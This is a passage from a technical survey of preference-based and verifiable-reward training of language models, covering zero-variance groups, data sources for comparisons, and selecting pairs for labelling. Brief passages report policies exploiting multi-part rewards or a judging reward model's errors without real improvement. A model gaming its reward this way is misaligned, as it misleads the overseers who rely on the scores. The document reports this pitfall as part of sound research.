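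Aphale and Liu explain the Qwen result as a cycle: similar answers produce equal scores, and equal scores stop learning and cause further decline. Equal scores probably did not start the decline. At an 18.7% success rate, the formula gives zero variance in only 19% of groups, and with no KL penalty, those groups contributed no update of their own. By step 50, the success rate had already fallen to 8.5%. Something else must have lowered it. The growing number of zero-variance groups may then have made recovery harder.

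### Remedies that save computation or reuse the same scores

The simplest remedy is to drop zero-variance groups from the batch average. If half the groups contribute zero, averaging over all of them halves the update. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that dropping them raised the final performance of a model with 8 billion parameters, as did permanently removing prompts once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. However, when the researchers later removed one choice at a time from their finished recipe, most versions ended up performing about equally well.

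Dropping zero-variance groups doesn't prevent every instability on hard problems. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) describes runs with both a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, in which randomness could rise suddenly when a rare correct answer appeared. Excluding zero-variance groups from both terms reduced these rises but did not prevent them. Removing both terms gave the most stable training on the hard set.

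*DAPO* (2025) introduced *dynamic sampling*, which drops these groups and samples other prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. When this was added last, after several other changes to GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 42 to 50. The replacement groups add information about other prompts but none about the dropped ones.

Dynamic sampling can be expensive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one pass and one fail on a prompt takes on average

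1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

samples, which is about 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. Switching to other prompts avoids the hardest cases, but *Confucius3-Math* (2025) still reports generating three to nine times as many samples per batch. Comparisons by number of updates hide this cost. The DAPO developers argue that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long answers already determine how long each batch takes.

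The evidence for better accuracy is also mixed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked, around step 75. It suggests that the method may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only worse ones. But DAPO discards whole groups rather than individual answers, so either the implementation differed or something else caused the result.

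*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also objects that, on hard prompts, dynamic sampling mainly strengthens the penalty on wrong answers. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, a wrong answer belongs to an all-wrong group 93% of the time. Dropping those groups makes the average penalty per remaining wrong answer about 15 times as large, while the average reward for correct answers hardly changes. But the advantages within each remaining group are unchanged and still add up to zero, so correct and wrong answers have equal total weight.

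An operator can also avoid generating groups of answers that all score the same. *LEEPS* (2026) predicts which prompts will produce mixed scores and samples answers only for those. This saves more computation than discarding answers afterwards if the predictions are good.

Another approach alters the advantages so that zero-variance groups still produce an update. Hu and colleagues add two invented scores, 0 and 1, to each group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. A group of eight correct answers then has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so each answer gets an advantage of +0.33 before further adjustments. In a group of eight wrong answers, each gets −0.33. Work by He and colleagues also adds invented scores and reports accuracy gains of 4–6 percentage points on maths benchmarks, though they acknowledge that this biases the update. They also report a 58–63% fall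 in zero-variance groups, but invented scores create variance by construction, so only the accuracy gains are evidence of better learning.

*COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses real scores instead, comparing a prompt's success rate with the batch average. A *critic*, a separate network that predicts the expected score, can serve the same purpose. If it predicts 0.9 and all eight answers pass, each answer did slightly better than expected. Wei and colleagues found that training with a critic generally did better than GRPO when batches were small. On maths problems, GRPO had caught up by the time batches reached about 250 to 1,000 answers.

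Unlike GRPO, these methods use the fact that a group's answers were all correct or all wrong. But they don't evaluate any new answers, and the score alone still can't distinguish between answers in the group. Rewarding every sampled success may also narrow the policy further, because the most common correct answers are sampled most often and get the most reinforcement.

### Remedies that bring new information

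Sampling more answers to a hard prompt provides new information if one of them passes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives difficult prompts more samples, whereas DAPO uses the same group size for every prompt and so tends to discard the hardest. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 answers to provide 95% of the average update from a very large group, while a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, reports that larger groups reduced the zero-variance rate by 17%. About 5% of groups still had equal scores after all the paper's improvements.

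If the answers have narrowed, sampling them differently may work better than sampling more of them. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) spreads its samples across the policy's distribution instead of drawing them independently. This consistently produced fewer zero-variance groups, and the training reward rose faster. This method can't produce answers to which the policy gives almost no probability.

Extra randomness doesn't necessarily help. Aphale and Liu took the model whose outputs had narrowed most and retrained it with label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over all possible next words. Retraining raised its success rate before GRPO to 60%, but during GRPO it never solved more than 21.4% of problems within ten attempts, the worst result in the study.

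When the policy has mastered a task, harder prompts provide new information because it does not yet reliably answer them correctly. For a pass/fail check, the best prompts are those the policy solves about half the time, and these change as training goes on.

When a task is too hard for the model to solve, partial credit can still distinguish one failed attempt from another. For example, a program that passes seven of ten tests can score higher than one that passes none. Verma recommends partial credit when rewards stay at zero, but found that a policy could exploit a reward made of several parts without getting better at the task. The remedy was to make the other parts of the reward depend on correctness.

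Correct solutions from elsewhere can also turn an all-wrong group into a mixed one. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one failed answer with a stored correct answer from earlier in training, when one exists. This restores information the policy has lost through narrowing, but it can't help with tasks the policy has never solved. Solutions to those tasks have to come from a person or a stronger model. Ba and colleagues point out that this is supervision beyond the check's score, so an improvement from it is not evidence that the policy could have learned from the score alone.

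### Preferences among correct answers

Even when half the sampled answers pass and half fail, the rewards only distinguish passes from fails. Suppose two proofs are both correct, but one is clear and the other is almost unreadable. The check gives both a reward of 1, however many times the policy produces them. Unlike an even split between evaluators, this tie provides no information about how people weigh clarity against other qualities, because the check doesn't measure clarity.

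Training still changes which correct answers the policy gives. It may favour the clear proof if clarity correlates with correctness in the sampled answers, or the unreadable one if the starting model already tended to write that way. The measured success rate would be the same in either case. An operator who cares about the difference needs evaluators to compare correct answers with each other, and can take those answers from groups in which every answer passes.

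## Choosing where the compared responses come from

The two responses in a comparison don't have to come from the current policy. An operator can take one or both from the reference policy, an earlier round, another model or a person. Each source exposes different mistakes in the reward model:

| Source | Mistakes it can expose | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Scores that are too high for responses the model now gives | Near-copies, and nothing about responses the model has stopped giving |
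| Reference policy | Scores that are too low for responses that training has made rare | Often clearly worse, so the labels become predictable |
| Earlier rounds | Changes for the worse from one round to the next | Many of the current policy's habits and gaps |
| Other models | Wrong scores for responses that no version of the policy gives | The reward model may learn to recognise the source |
| Human writing | Wrong scores for responses that models rarely give | Slow and expensive to collect |

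Human-written responses can expose errors in a reward model that model-written responses may not. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes two answers that Anthropic researchers wrote to a question about US presidential elections. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was fluent, detailed and subtly wrong. The reward model scored the wrong answer much higher, perhaps because it had been trained only on model-written responses. Human writing isn't always better, though. In the same work, crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time.

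### The case for the policy's own responses

Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and they blamed a shortage of labelled responses in that range. A trained policy produces high-scoring responses, so they expected comparisons of its outputs to teach the reward model finer distinctions between good responses.

Crowdworkers chatted with the models, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful one. The comparisons came in three batches:

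- 44,000 from the starting model, which had 52 billion parameters.
- 52,000 from the starting model with a filter, which usually generated 16 responses and kept the one with the highest reward.
- 22,000 from a succession of trained policies, updated about once a week for five weeks.

With each update, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy on all of them. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones trained on only the first two batches.

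The later policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To remove these advantages, Bai and colleagues trained two more policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only the first batch and the other an equal mixture of all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This experiment controls for the amount of data but not for who labelled it, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved. Only a third of the mixture came from trained policies, so the result supports adding on-policy comparisons to older data, but not relying on them alone.

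Their final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from the first batch, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. They think accuracy fell because better responses are harder to tell apart. A narrower range of responses could produce the same decline. They warn that this kind of training tends to lower a policy's entropy (the randomness of its outputs), which would limit the diversity of the new data. As a partial remedy, they collected responses from several versions of the policy at once.

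They report the quality of the new responses from online training but not their variety, so it's unclear how well this remedy worked. They also discarded comparisons with the weakest preference rating. Like Meta's filter for Llama 3, this would hide a rise in near-ties.

### What a second source adds

The three-response example shows how much a second source can help. At β = 0.1, the narrowed policy gives A with probability 0.9966 and B with probability 0.0034. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. If each pair takes one response from each policy, the chance that it compares A with B is

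0.9966 × 0.3 + 0.0034 × 0.6 = 0.301

An operator therefore needs about 332 pairs to get 100 such contests, compared with 14,900 when both responses come from the narrowed policy. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

| Sources of the two responses | Pairs for 100 contests, A against B | A against C | B against C | Labels to estimate one shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed policy, twice | 14,900 | 6.7 million | 2 billion | 63,000 |
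| Narrowed policy and the β = 1 policy | 447 | 2,230 | 656,000 | 1,140 |
| Narrowed policy and reference policy | 332 | 1,000 | 296,000 | 670 |
| Reference policy, twice | 278 | 833 | 1,670 | 520 |

The last column returns to the case where a single feature, with values 1, 0.5 and 0, determines all three rewards, and the operator wants a standard error of 0.2. In general, if the sources have average features μ₁ and μ₂ and feature covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

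E[d dᵀ] = Σ₁ + Σ₂ + (μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ

For the narrowed policy and the reference policy, the three terms are 0.0008, 0.1125 and 0.0617. Almost all the information comes from the reference policy's variety and the difference between the two policies' averages.

Taking both responses from the reference policy looks best in the table only because that policy already gives A 60% of the time. After long training, the current policy's most common response might be one that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 attempts. Only 0.2% of reference pairs would then include it, while nearly every mixed pair would. An operator who used only reference pairs would learn almost nothing about the model's current outputs.

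The last term of the formula is also limited, because it adds information along only one direction, the difference between the two averages. If each source has converged on a single response, labels on that pair can't separate the effects of qualities that differ together, like length and detail in the earlier example. A third source that differs in another way would help more than further labels on the first two.

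The current policy may also improve so much that comparing it with the reference policy gives little information. In the earlier one-feature example, information peaked when the better response won 92% of the time. If the current policy beats the reference policy in nearly every comparison, it is probably better to compare it with a more recent version that it beats about nine times in ten. The repaired self-judging loop described earlier took many of its rejected responses from the initial model, which works only while that model's responses still provide a useful contrast.

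### When outside responses teach more

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested on-policy and off-policy data on several small models. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which several other models had answered each prompt. For the on-policy pairs, the model being trained answered the same prompts twice. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets, so only the responses differed.

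Each model went through two rounds of DPO, with every combination of the two kinds of data. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points. The boundary score in the last column is part of a test Sun and colleagues propose for choosing between the sources.

| Model | Earlier training round | Off-policy gain | On-policy gain | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
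| Llama 3 8B | None | +3.14 | +9.45 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | Off-policy | +0.10 | +12.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | On-policy | +2.32 | +10.48 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | +12.65 | +5.58 | 0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | Off-policy | +3.00 | +12.51 | 0.66 |
| Zephyr 7B | On-policy | +8.52 | +5.46 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | None | +0.16 | −1.60 | 0.23 |
| Phi-2 | Off-policy | +0.47 | −1.05 | 0.25 |
| Phi-2 | On-policy | +1.52 | +1.34 | 0.23 |

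On-policy data were always better than off-policy data for Llama 3, which had been through preference training before the experiment. They were always worse for Phi-2, the smallest of the three models. Zephyr gained more from off-policy data at first, but after one round of it, on-policy data helped about four times as much.

Sun and colleagues explain this pattern with two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model can't yet recognize good responses and rarely produces them, so it needs diverse examples from other sources. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it can already produce good responses and benefits most from high-quality examples, which can now come from its own samples.

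Their test for the boundary between the stages takes two on-policy and two off-policy responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares each on-policy response with each off-policy one. The boundary score is the share of these comparisons that the on-policy responses win. (The paper's table defines it as the off-policy share, but its algorithm and results fit the on-policy share.) They recommend on-policy data when the score is above 0.5. They ran the test on 2,000 prompts, which took about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

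The test picked the better source in 14 of 15 comparisons, including those with two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Always choosing off-policy data would have been right in 11, so the test has some value, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Llama 3 and one switch by Zephyr. The test failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when PairRM preferred the on-policy responses 58% of the time but off-policy data produced the larger gain. Sun and colleagues then used GPT-4 to compare a random on-policy response with the better response from each off-policy pair, and the on-policy response won only 46% of the time. The test's result therefore depends on the judge and on which responses are compared.

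A high score doesn't guarantee stable training either. With SLiC-HF, another way of training on comparisons, Llama 3 scored 0.66 after an off-policy round, but on-policy training then cut its win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%.

### Is diversity the cause?

The boundary test measures which source gives better responses, not how diverse they are. The simpler rule of learning from whichever source is better would fit most of the table. After its off-policy round, Zephyr probably gained more from its own responses because they had improved.

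Sun and colleagues have evidence against the simpler rule. They built a third set of pairs by sampling both responses from Llama 3. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr and of higher quality than UltraFeedback's, with GPT-4 preferring a random Llama response to UltraFeedback's chosen one 59% of the time. Yet training on them raised untrained Zephyr's win rate by only 5.41 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did and less than half as much as UltraFeedback did. Something other than average quality must have mattered in this first round. After an off-policy round, the Llama pairs helped more than UltraFeedback, adding 8.55 points compared with 3.00.

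Sun and colleagues define the diversity of a pair as the difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives to its two responses, which may not capture variety of content. A response's log-probability is a sum over its words, so a long answer and its one-line summary can count as very diverse, while two different answers that are equally probable have zero diversity. The feature difference d would be a better measure of how much a model could learn from a comparison.

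Label quality is another possible explanation. UltraFeedback often pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's, so even a small judge can usually pick the better one. Two samples from Llama 3 are closer in quality, so PairRM probably made more mistakes on them. The second off-policy round also seems to have reused the first round's pairs, which could largely explain why its gain was small, even if the model had not changed stage. A cleaner test would match the pairs on quality and label accuracy, use new pairs in every round, and vary only d.

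### Different sources for different tasks

Some of the disagreement about on-policy data comes from averaging over different tasks. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, and compared win rates by type of prompt:

| Type of prompt | On-policy advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maths | +5.72 |
| Coding | +7.02 |
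| Creative writing | −2.85 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.29 |

On-policy data worked better for tasks with right or wrong answers, and off-policy data worked better for tasks where people may like many different answers. The difference wasn't due to longer answers. A plausible reason is that a model's own failed attempts at a maths problem contain the mistakes it needs to stop making, while the stories it writes are too similar for it to learn what else readers might enjoy.

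*3D-Properties* (2024) reports that DPO was most stable and performed best when both responses were on-policy, and that adding off-policy data made it worse. In the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were a dataset's own solutions and the rejected ones came from an older, weaker model, so many of these pairs may have been too easy to tell apart for the model to learn much from them.

Li and Khashabi propose drawing half the training data from each source and applying ordinary DPO. They report an average gain of 6.03 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 over using either source alone, and of 3.05 points over two more complicated ways of combining them. These averages match the results for only one of their two models, Tulu 3 8B, which had not yet been through preference training. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had, the gains are about 3.0 and 1.8 points. All the methods used the same number of pairs, so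 the mixture's gains didn't come from more data.

An equal split also did better than the other proportions they tried. But their on-policy responses all came from the starting model, before this training could narrow its outputs. By the tenth round of a loop, an on-policy pair may contain much less information, so the best split could be quite different.

They also tried to get variety from the model itself. Training on responses sampled at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 gave win rates of 26.94%, 26.77% and 26.18%, and asking the model for different answers gave 21.41%, compared with 29.41% for the mixture. The extra variety from the model itself came mostly from bad responses. A separate reward model gave the mixture's responses an average score of −3.39, compared with −9.44 for responses sampled at temperature 1 and lower scores for the other attempts.

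### Quality of the chosen responses

These scores suggest that outside responses help because they are good rather than because they are different. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* supports this view with a more controlled experiment, which used a reward model to score responses and build training sets that varied either the quality of the chosen responses or the gap between chosen and rejected ones. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points, but widening the gap with identical chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4.

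However, the gap in this experiment is a difference in score, so the result provides little evidence about differences in content. Comparing two responses with nearly equal scores can still be informative if their content differs.

Quality also doesn't fully explain how well mixtures work. Li and Khashabi mixed UltraFeedback's responses with the model's own, which presumably lowered the average score, yet training on the mixture gave a higher win rate than training on UltraFeedback alone. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* similarly found that making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the off-policy data had high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when the chosen responses were low-quality. Raising the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. A small on-policy share seems to help a model learn from good off-policy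 responses, but it can't replace them.

### Learning the source instead of the preference

All these experiments measure how good the trained policy is, but a policy can improve partly by copying good responses, not only by learning what evaluators want. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO is close to imitating the chosen responses. In its tests, the comparisons added little to imitation. This version of DPO reached win rates of 19.0% and 37.6% on two datasets, and imitation alone reached 18.7% and 35.8%.

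Copying also picks up habits that evaluators don't care about. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The same work proves that DPO's best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y) × (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β)

Now suppose that an outside model opens 30% of its answers with a greeting and the reference policy opens 3% of its answers with one. Evaluators are indifferent to greetings but prefer the outside answer every time for other reasons. If every pair sets an outside answer against one from the reference policy, and greetings are unrelated to the rest of the answer, the formula gives these results:

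| β | Share of the trained policy's answers that open with a greeting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% |

At β = 1, the policy copies the outside model's habit exactly, and at smaller values it exaggerates the habit. The labels can't correct this, because evaluators prefer the outside model's answer whether or not it has a greeting. Comparing two answers from the outside model would correct it, because evaluators would choose answers with a greeting no more often than their quality justified.

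So a mixture needs comparisons both within and between sources. Without comparisons between sources, nothing directly tests whether the reward model scores one source too highly relative to another. Li and Khashabi's rule, which pools two sets of pairs, seems to produce mainly comparisons within each source.

### Reusing labels from earlier rounds

Labels from earlier rounds cost nothing more to use, but they describe responses the policy may no longer give. *Importance weighting* is the standard correction. It multiplies each old pair's contribution to the reward model's loss by how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair than its original source was:

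weight = [π_now(y₁) × π_now(y₂)] / [π_old(y₁) × π_old(y₂)]

In the three-response example, suppose all the old pairs came from the reference policy and the current policy is the β = 0.1 one. A pair of A and B gets a weight of 0.019, and a pair of A and C gets 0.00013, about 150 times less. If the reward model is too simple to fit both comparisons, it will fit the comparison of A and B at the expense of the one with C. This suits an operator who wants accurate scores for current responses, but not one who wants to find out whether evaluators would like C, because the labels with that information get very little weight.

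The weights also require the old source to overlap with the current policy. If the old source never gave a response, there is no label to reweight, and a tiny positive probability hardly helps. Suppose the old source gave a response one time in a million and the current policy gives it half the time. The response has about a 2% chance of appearing among 10,000 old pairs. If it does appear, it multiplies its pair's weight by 500,000, and that one label may outweigh all the others.

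*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. Since the error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a largest weight of 100 can require 10,000 times as many labels as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee. In the Anthropic runs mentioned earlier, a typical response had become e^25 times as likely, so a typical pair of responses would have a weight of around e^50.

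The method alternately retrains the reward model, using reweighted labels from the starting model, and trains the policy further. A large reward model replaced human evaluators and was also used to evaluate the results. On a summarisation task, three stages raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 80.5% to 89.6% in a single run. Gains on a chatbot task were about 3 points.

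The weights probably had little to do with this. To keep them from varying too much, the researchers capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no weight could exceed 1.0023, and a pair that had become e^50 times less likely would still get about 0.95. Their other main change was to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The researchers tested different powers, but they didn't retrain the reward model with exactly equal weights, which would show whether reweighting contributed to the remaining 4 points.

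Moving the starting point of the penalty also lets narrowing build up from stage to stage, as in the earlier example of ten rounds at β = 1. The researchers grouped 20 answers to each prompt by meaning and found an average of 11.9 groups under ordinary training and 11.3 under their method, a small loss but one that came after only three stages.

An operator with data from several rounds can keep the weights under control by dividing by the probability of a pair under the whole pool:

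weight = [π_now(y₁) × π_now(y₂)] / Σ share_k × π_k(y₁) × π_k(y₂)

The sum runs over the sources in the pool, and share_k is the fraction of pairs from source k. If a tenth of the pairs come from the current policy, the denominator is at least a tenth of the numerator, so no weight can exceed 10. Adding a few on-policy labels can therefore make it much safer to reuse a large stock of old ones.

This calculation needs the probability of each response under every source, which an operator won't have for human writing and may not have for other companies' models. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, offer an alternative that needs only unlabelled responses from the new source. They train the reward model on the labelled data while also training its internal features to be indistinguishable between the two sources. With labels in English only, this raised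 average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese text from 62.1% to 66.1%.

Translation suits the method because the preference should stay the same when the language changes. The method is riskier when the sources differ in something evaluators care about. If C is good because of how it differs from A, a reward model that learns to ignore the difference will give C the wrong score.

### Choosing and revising a mixture

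No experiment described here tests a complete recipe over many rounds of a narrowing loop. The following procedure combines the calculations with the results that seem most reliable:

1. **Decide what the labels are for.** An operator who only wants better answers can favour the sources that already give the best ones. Someone who wants to know what evaluators think of a rare type of response has to include that type, however seldom the policy produces it.
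2. **Compare the sources on each type of task.** Sample responses from the current policy and from every other source to the same prompts, and have the evaluator pick winners. Two thousand prompts were enough for Sun and colleagues. If the evaluator is a model, people should check a sample of its choices, because a different judge may reverse the result.
3. **Start with about half the pairs from the current policy.** Use more for maths and code and less for open-ended writing. Remove poor outside responses first: Li and Khashabi found that keeping only the best 40% of their off-policy data improved the mixture further.
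4. **Divide the other half between two kinds of pair.** Some should set the current policy against another source, preferably one that it beats often but not always. The rest should compare two responses from the same outside source, so that the reward model can't rely on recognising who wrote them.
5. **Estimate the information before paying for labels.** Average p(1 − p) d dᵀ separately for each kind of pair. If every kind leaves the same direction undetermined, a different source will help more than a different split. Drawing responses from a pool of many models also gives the operator more pairs to choose from.
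6. **Revise the shares after each round.** Run the before-and-after accuracy test described earlier on each source separately, and move labels towards the sources where accuracy rises most.
7. **Keep a small share from every source.** A tenth from the current policy limits the weights on older labels, and also catches responses that the reward model has begun to overrate. Outside sources need a minimum share too, because their scores can drift as the reward model changes. Record where each response came from and, if possible, its log-probability at the time, since recovering that later requires a saved copy of the model that wrote it.

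## Choosing which pairs to send to evaluators

Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and an operator may be able to pay for a judgment on only one. *Active selection* means choosing the pairs whose labels are expected to be most informative. Choosing at random is the obvious alternative, and it works better than one might expect.

### Four selection rules

Most selection rules are versions of these four:

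- The *determinant rule*, which statisticians call D-optimal design, picks the pair that most increases the determinant of the total Fisher information. A larger determinant means that a smaller range of weights fits the labels.
- The *disagreement rule* asks an ensemble of reward models to predict the evaluator's choice, and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most.
- The *near-tie rule* picks the pair with a predicted probability closest to 0.5.
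- The *large-gap rule* picks the pair with the largest predicted difference in reward.

If M is the information collected so far, labelling a pair with feature difference d multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) s², where s² = dᵀM⁻¹d

Here s is the current standard error of the pair's predicted reward gap. When s is small, the variance in the ensemble's predictions is roughly [p(1 − p)]² s². The disagreement rule therefore uses the square of p(1 − p) where the determinant rule uses p(1 − p) itself, which makes the disagreement rule less likely to pick a pair with a likely winner.

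Suppose evaluators care about detail and humour, and the current estimate of each weight is 1. Based on earlier labels, the standard error is 0.1 for the weight on detail and 0.3 for the weight on humour. The operator can get a label for one of four pairs. The values in the last column hold if the spread of the ensemble matches these standard errors.

| Pair | Difference in detail and humour | Predicted gap | Rise in the determinant | Standard deviation of the predicted choice |
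|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies | 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.8 points |
| Funny against thorough | −1, 1.1 | 0.1 | 3.0% | 8.4 points |
| Funny against dull | 0, 2 | 2 | 3.8% | 6.9 points |
| Detailed against vague | 5, 0 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.4 points |

Each rule picks a different pair. The near-tie rule picks the near-copies, which are almost worthless to compare. The disagreement rule picks the funny and thorough responses. The determinant rule picks the funny and dull responses, because they differ most in the quality that earlier labels left uncertain. The large-gap rule picks the last pair, even though the evaluator will almost certainly prefer the detailed response. That label adds little information about the weights, but it can still be useful for training a policy directly.

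The right pair to send changes as labels come in. After about 86 labels on the funny and dull pair, the determinant rule would switch to the funny and thorough one. An operator who ranks all the pairs once and labels the top thousand misses such changes and may collect the same information repeatedly. Shen, Sun and Ton tested the determinant rule and got better results from small batches with frequent retraining.

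Rules can also be combined. *AERO* (2026) drops pairs for which the ensemble's average prediction is close to a tie, then picks from the rest by disagreement. This removes near-copies, but a strict threshold would also remove the funny and thorough pair, which is the disagreement rule's first choice here.

### Sixteen responses and a hundred heads

The largest reported gain from a method with active selection comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Their method repeats these steps:

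1. Take 64 new prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. For each of the 120 pairs per prompt, have 100 small networks, or *heads*, predict which response the evaluator will choose.
3. Send the evaluator the pair with the greatest variance in those predictions.
4. Update the reward model, the heads and the policy, then move on to the next 64 prompts.

The heads share one language model's internal state, so together they add well under 5% to its parameters. Each head adds the outputs of two networks, one trained and one fixed at its random starting weights, to the main reward estimate. Training makes the heads' predictions agree where the labels determine the answer. Elsewhere, the fixed random networks keep the predictions different.

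One prompt was to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." An evaluator might prefer one answer in the first pair for its wording, but both give the same label, so the preference wouldn't help determine which label is right. A rule that selects near-ties could easily have chosen that pair, since any sensible reward model would predict a preference probability close to 0.5 for it.

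If 15 of the 16 responses had said "positive" in some form and one had said "neutral", only 15 of the 120 possible pairs would have contained different answers, so a randomly chosen pair would have had a 12.5% chance of being one of them.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched *offline* training on 200,000 labels, in which all the responses come from the starting model. The overall saving is smaller than the tenfold reduction in labels, because each label also requires generating 16 responses to its prompt and another 16 to a fresh prompt for training the policy.

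### How much of the gain came from selection

The tenfold figure reflects both pair selection and online training, in which the responses come from the current policy. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that sent the evaluator two of the same 16 responses, chosen at random. Its improvement over offline training measures the gain from training online, and the full method's further improvement measures the gain from selection.

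Online training did much better than offline training, and selection improved results further. Asghari and colleagues plot the curves but don't give a separate multiple for each step, so we can't attribute a tenfold gain to selection alone.

Neither comparison fully isolates the factor being tested. The online versions add a small positive number to every training signal for the policy, and performance eventually collapsed without it. They also train the policy partly on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. The version with selection also has a larger reward head, though Asghari and colleagues report that a larger head didn't help the other methods.

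The evaluators were simulated. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both responses, then chose between them at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. Its choices were unaffected by fatigue and followed exactly the formula that the learner assumes. The same reward model also calculated the final win rates, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors would have looked better than it was.

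Real people may also struggle with the selected pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that questions chosen only for their informativeness can be hard to answer. For example, one response may be better on a point that few evaluators can check. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that choose the evaluator along with the pair, which would help if some evaluators have the expertise to judge it.

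The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

and extended both curves until one million labels with selection matched one billion offline. The first figure is 5 times the number of training prompts they had, and the second is 5,000 times.

The projected gain depends heavily on the fitted exponents. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If it were 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 70. The projection also assumes that the policy's samples will stay varied enough for the curve to continue, which is doubtful if the policy narrows.

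Selecting pairs also helped train reward models in smaller experiments. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and updated only the reward model. Their best method, *double Thompson sampling*, drew two plausible reward functions at random and compared the response that each ranked highest. It needed far fewer labels to reach high performance than choosing pairs at random did.

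Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on 1,400 labels. The model correctly predicted 59.6% of test choices when its training pairs were chosen by pairing the leading response with the most uncertain rival, and 56.1% when they were chosen at random. The random-pair figure fell to 54.9% in a single run with 3,500 labels, so chance variation in these experiments is not much smaller than the gain. Cercola and colleagues also point out that in the original work on RLHF, selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement sometimes made results worse.

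### When random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from selection in online DPO. It tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, each trained on about 10,000 examples, using several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. Each setting was repeated with three random seeds.

Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Some of these differences were large. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B's win rate was 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with selected ones.

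Selection was also slow. A cycle of generating, selecting and updating took 180.93 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random pairs. The extra time matters most when the judge is a cheap model. When people supply the labels, about three extra minutes on one graphics processor may cost less than the labeling it avoids, if selection does reduce the number of labels needed.

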